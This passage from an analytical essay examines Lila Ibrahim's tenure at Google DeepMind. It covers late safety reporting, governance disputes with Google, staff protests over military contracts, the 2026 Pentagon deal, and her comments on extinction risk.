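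The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he suspected Google either had not finished its tests or was holding the results back until a full launch. Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, concluding that the model had become significantly better at hacking, among other things, but was not yet dangerous.

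In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter to Hassabis organised by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers. A spokesperson replied that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

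Google has a partial defence on timing. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses it of violating only "the spirit" of its pledge to assess risks before deployment, since it may well have done the tests and been slow to write them up. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. At Seoul, Google promised to explain how governments and others took part in its assessments, but it did not answer when reporters asked directly in April, and it named testers only in August. A government test after release also comes too late to affect the decision to deploy.

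Other AI companies were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and when the letter came out xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Competition probably explains Google's delay better than indifference does, but the internal review group was supposed to make DeepMind careful under this kind of pressure.

No source ties Ibrahim to the decision to release the model without a report. The parliamentarians wrote to Hassabis, Doshi defended the release, and none of these reports on the dispute mentions Ibrahim. But her own description of her job suggests she was fairly close to the decision. If every model went to the group she co-chaired, Gemini 2.5 Pro did too, and the staff responsible for its safety evaluations probably worked under her. It isn't publicly known whether she agreed to publish late, argued against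 it and lost, or had no say in the timing. She was still COO at the end of that year, and Royle describes her move to the readiness post in 2026 as a promotion.

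## Whether later events bear out her reasons

When Ibrahim joined in 2018, she trusted DeepMind's founders to build AI carefully and Google to let them. Most later events test her trust in Google, because Google made the biggest decisions and she had to defend them or keep quiet.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders did not simply trust Google either, and negotiated for years for more independence. They were almost certainly doing so when Ibrahim arrived. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, mentions two of their proposals, a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. The public found out in May from a Wall Street Journal story by Parmy Olson, which TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarises.

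Alphabet's refusal is understandable. It had been covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and under a nonprofit structure it might have kept paying while losing its say over the results.

DeepMind's owner ended up overseeing it. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. TIME later reported that the independent board DeepMind's founders had asked for in 2014 met only once. Google soon replaced that board with its AI Principles, a company-wide policy that let it build potentially harmful technology if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

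Ibrahim had no known part in the talks, and nobody has said publicly whether Hassabis told her about them before she accepted. If he did, her confidence in 2018 looks more reasonable, since she could have expected the founders to win some legal protection for their values. But she would also have known that the founders thought they needed that protection. After 2021, they had to rely on Google's goodwill and on being too valuable to ignore.

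### Signing the Statement on AI Risk

Ibrahim signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, and as far as outsiders can tell, the decision was her own. The statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the industry signed it, including Hassabis, Legg, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Her signature is good evidence that she took the danger seriously by then. It is weaker evidence of her independence, because her chief executive had also signed, and the statement did not commit signatories to anything, so they could keep training larger models.

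Shortly afterwards, Ibrahim told TNW by email that people should take "new and emerging risks" extremely seriously, and gave bias, safety and inequality as examples. She also defended DeepMind's scientific method of testing hypotheses and submitting results to peer review, on the grounds that the route to advanced AI was still unclear. Testing and peer review are a sensible way to find out whether a system treats people unfairly. They help less with the risk of extinction, because researchers can test parts of the problem, such as whether a model deceives its users, but can't wait for an extinction to happen and learn from it.

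### Her answer to the staff letter of 2024

On 16 May 2024, DeepMind employees began circulating a letter that called on the company to stop working with military organisations. Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the staff, signed it. They were worried about Google's cloud business, which was selling AI developed at DeepMind to governments and armed forces. The letter linked to reporting on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and on a direct contract between Google and the Israeli military.

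The signatories wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a new body to prevent such use in future. They also wrote that they believed the leadership shared their concerns.

At a staff meeting in June, somebody asked the executives to respond, and Ibrahim answered. According to meeting notes that TIME reviewed, she told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally required to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. She added that she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, and that it was why she had joined the company and stayed.

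Ibrahim's assurance was narrower than the one DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014. As TIME describes it, Google had promised that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology, while Ibrahim promised only that DeepMind would not make certain applications itself. The signatories were asking about sales to militaries through Google Cloud. If an army bought a general-purpose model this way and used it to sort intelligence reports, that would break the 2014 promise but arguably not hers.

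She relied on the contracts to govern customers' behaviour. Google's acceptable use policy forbids using its products for violence that can cause death or serious harm, but several Google workers told TIME that the company has limited insight into what government customers do with its systems. The policy is much less useful if Google can't check whether customers are breaking it. Google replied that Nimbus was not "directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory called an earlier company statement on Nimbus "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant. Four people told TIME that by August Google had met none of the three demands.

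Her remark about why she joined is also hard to reconcile with what she said in 2018, when she credited the ethics and values of DeepMind's team. Google adopted its AI Principles only that year, after a backlash over Project Maven, an earlier defence contract, so it can't have had much of a record of following them when she accepted the job. Her later account deserves less weight than the 2018 one, because an executive facing worried staff has an obvious reason to give the parent company more credit than she otherwise would. She may, however, have meant Google and DeepMind together, or the notes may have shortened a longer answer.

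She was defending a policy she had probably not made. The cloud business was outside her control, and one DeepMind employee had told TIME that April that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

### Google drops its weapons pledge

In February 2025, eight months after the staff meeting, Google removed from its AI Principles the commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, writes that many engineers were angry and saw Google as backtracking. Hassabis defended the change in his interview with Perrigo that year. Ibrahim does not seem to have commented on it publicly.

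The old pledge had never stopped Google from selling AI to armed forces, so the change mattered less for the cloud business than for what Google would build itself. Ibrahim had felt able to make her staff a promise only about what Google would build. There is no sign that DeepMind began designing weapons afterwards, but employees who wanted to hold the company to her promise could no longer cite a published Google rule.

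The change also affected her own work. The internal review group she co-chaired was by then judging projects against Google's principles, so the change removed its members' clearest reason for objecting to a weapons project.

### The Pentagon deal and the protests of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. An open letter asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider, and Fortune (2026) put the number of signatures at more than 600. Nolan reports that senior DeepMind researchers were among those who signed. The signatories were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, both of which Ibrahim had talked about in 2024.

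OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals similar to Google's. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. One can also reasonably argue that a democratic government should have access to the best technology, and someone who holds that view could still care a good deal about AI safety.

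The deal is harder to reconcile with what Ibrahim told her staff. Her promise may still be literally true, if DeepMind supplies a general model and the Pentagon decides how to use it. But "any lawful purpose" is a very broad permission, and Google can presumably see even less of what happens on a classified network than on an ordinary one. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said the decision made him ashamed to be associated with the laboratory.

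Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees had said publicly that they resigned over the deal. One was Alex Turner, who quit in June after more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team. He wrote that he had argued against the deal inside the company for months and had tried to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as an ally.

Turner's experience counts against the idea that people who care about risk should join a laboratory to influence it from within. It is only one case, and a safety researcher has less power than a chief operating officer. Still, Ibrahim had been close to the top of DeepMind for eight years when Google signed. It isn't publicly known whether she tried to prevent it, or wanted to.

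Other employees stayed, and in May a group of them in London began campaigning for union recognition. Nolan describes this as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. They wanted to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, where the two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union should represent. A Google spokesperson said the company would continue to negotiate in good faith.

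### Chief AI readiness officer

Ibrahim was no longer COO when Google signed the Pentagon deal. In January 2026 she became chief AI readiness officer, a new post. TIME, which discloses a technology partnership with Google, published the fullest description of the job in August. She tries to anticipate what future AI will be able to do, makes sure her teams have researched the implications, and prepares to test the new abilities and help set policies for them when they arrive. She works on this inside Google and with scientists, economists and governments' AI safety institutes.

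A Stackforce profile of her, apparently in her own words, lists the teams she leads, including one called Frontier AI Global Affairs and another for responsibility. So she seems to have kept much of the outward-facing and safety work she did as COO and given up the daily operations. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a new COO. Her operational duties may have gone to Hassabis, to several people or to someone whose appointment was not reported.

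The move could have reduced Ibrahim's influence, although Royle calls it a promotion. A COO can delay a project by not staffing it, while a readiness officer probably has to persuade someone else to delay it. But Ibrahim no longer has to balance safety reviews against delivery dates. It isn't clear whether she asked for the change.

The post fits well with her older reasons for joining, since much of her job is now preparing communities for new technology. "We're never going to have as much time to prepare as now," she told TIME. She expects every AI company to have a chief AI readiness officer eventually.

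### "Not zero"

In August 2026, Ibrahim told Royle that the odds of human extinction were "not zero". She said anything more precise would be "just me guessing", and put this down to being an engineer. She stood by the statement she had signed three years earlier, saying it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

Others in the field have been willing to guess. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Nobody can calculate these odds reliably, so Ibrahim has a point. She was just as sceptical of Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, saying that nobody can really predict what the future will look like.

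But "not zero" covers too wide a range of probabilities. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one in ten chance means 800 million. A company might reasonably go ahead at the lower risk with good precautions, but at the higher one it would need an extraordinary justification for building the technology at all. Engineers often estimate the chance of rare failures, and give a wide range when they are unsure. Ibrahim's job is to prepare governments for such risks, and even a rough range from her would give them some idea of how much preparation she thinks they need.

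She said it worries her that people don't always see catastrophes coming, as the pandemic had reminded her. She suggested treating apocalyptic science fiction films as cautionary tales.

### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's title

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI and science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He did not get the title of chief executive (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

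Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step" that continued a trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

Commercial pressure probably had a lot to do with it. Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next big model, had missed three release dates, and several leading researchers had left for rivals. In a memo quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but also that the company had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". He knows the careful approach, since he wrote the account of AlphaFold's release with Ibrahim and others in 2022, but DeepMind wasn't trying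 to catch up with a competitor when it released AlphaFold.

Ibrahim stayed, and Royle describes her as one of the most senior executives "left standing" at the laboratory. She had joined in 2018 as Hassabis's partner in building it, and she trusted DeepMind in good part because she trusted him. Hassabis still advises Kavukcuoglu from the London office, but Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and doesn't have to take the advice.
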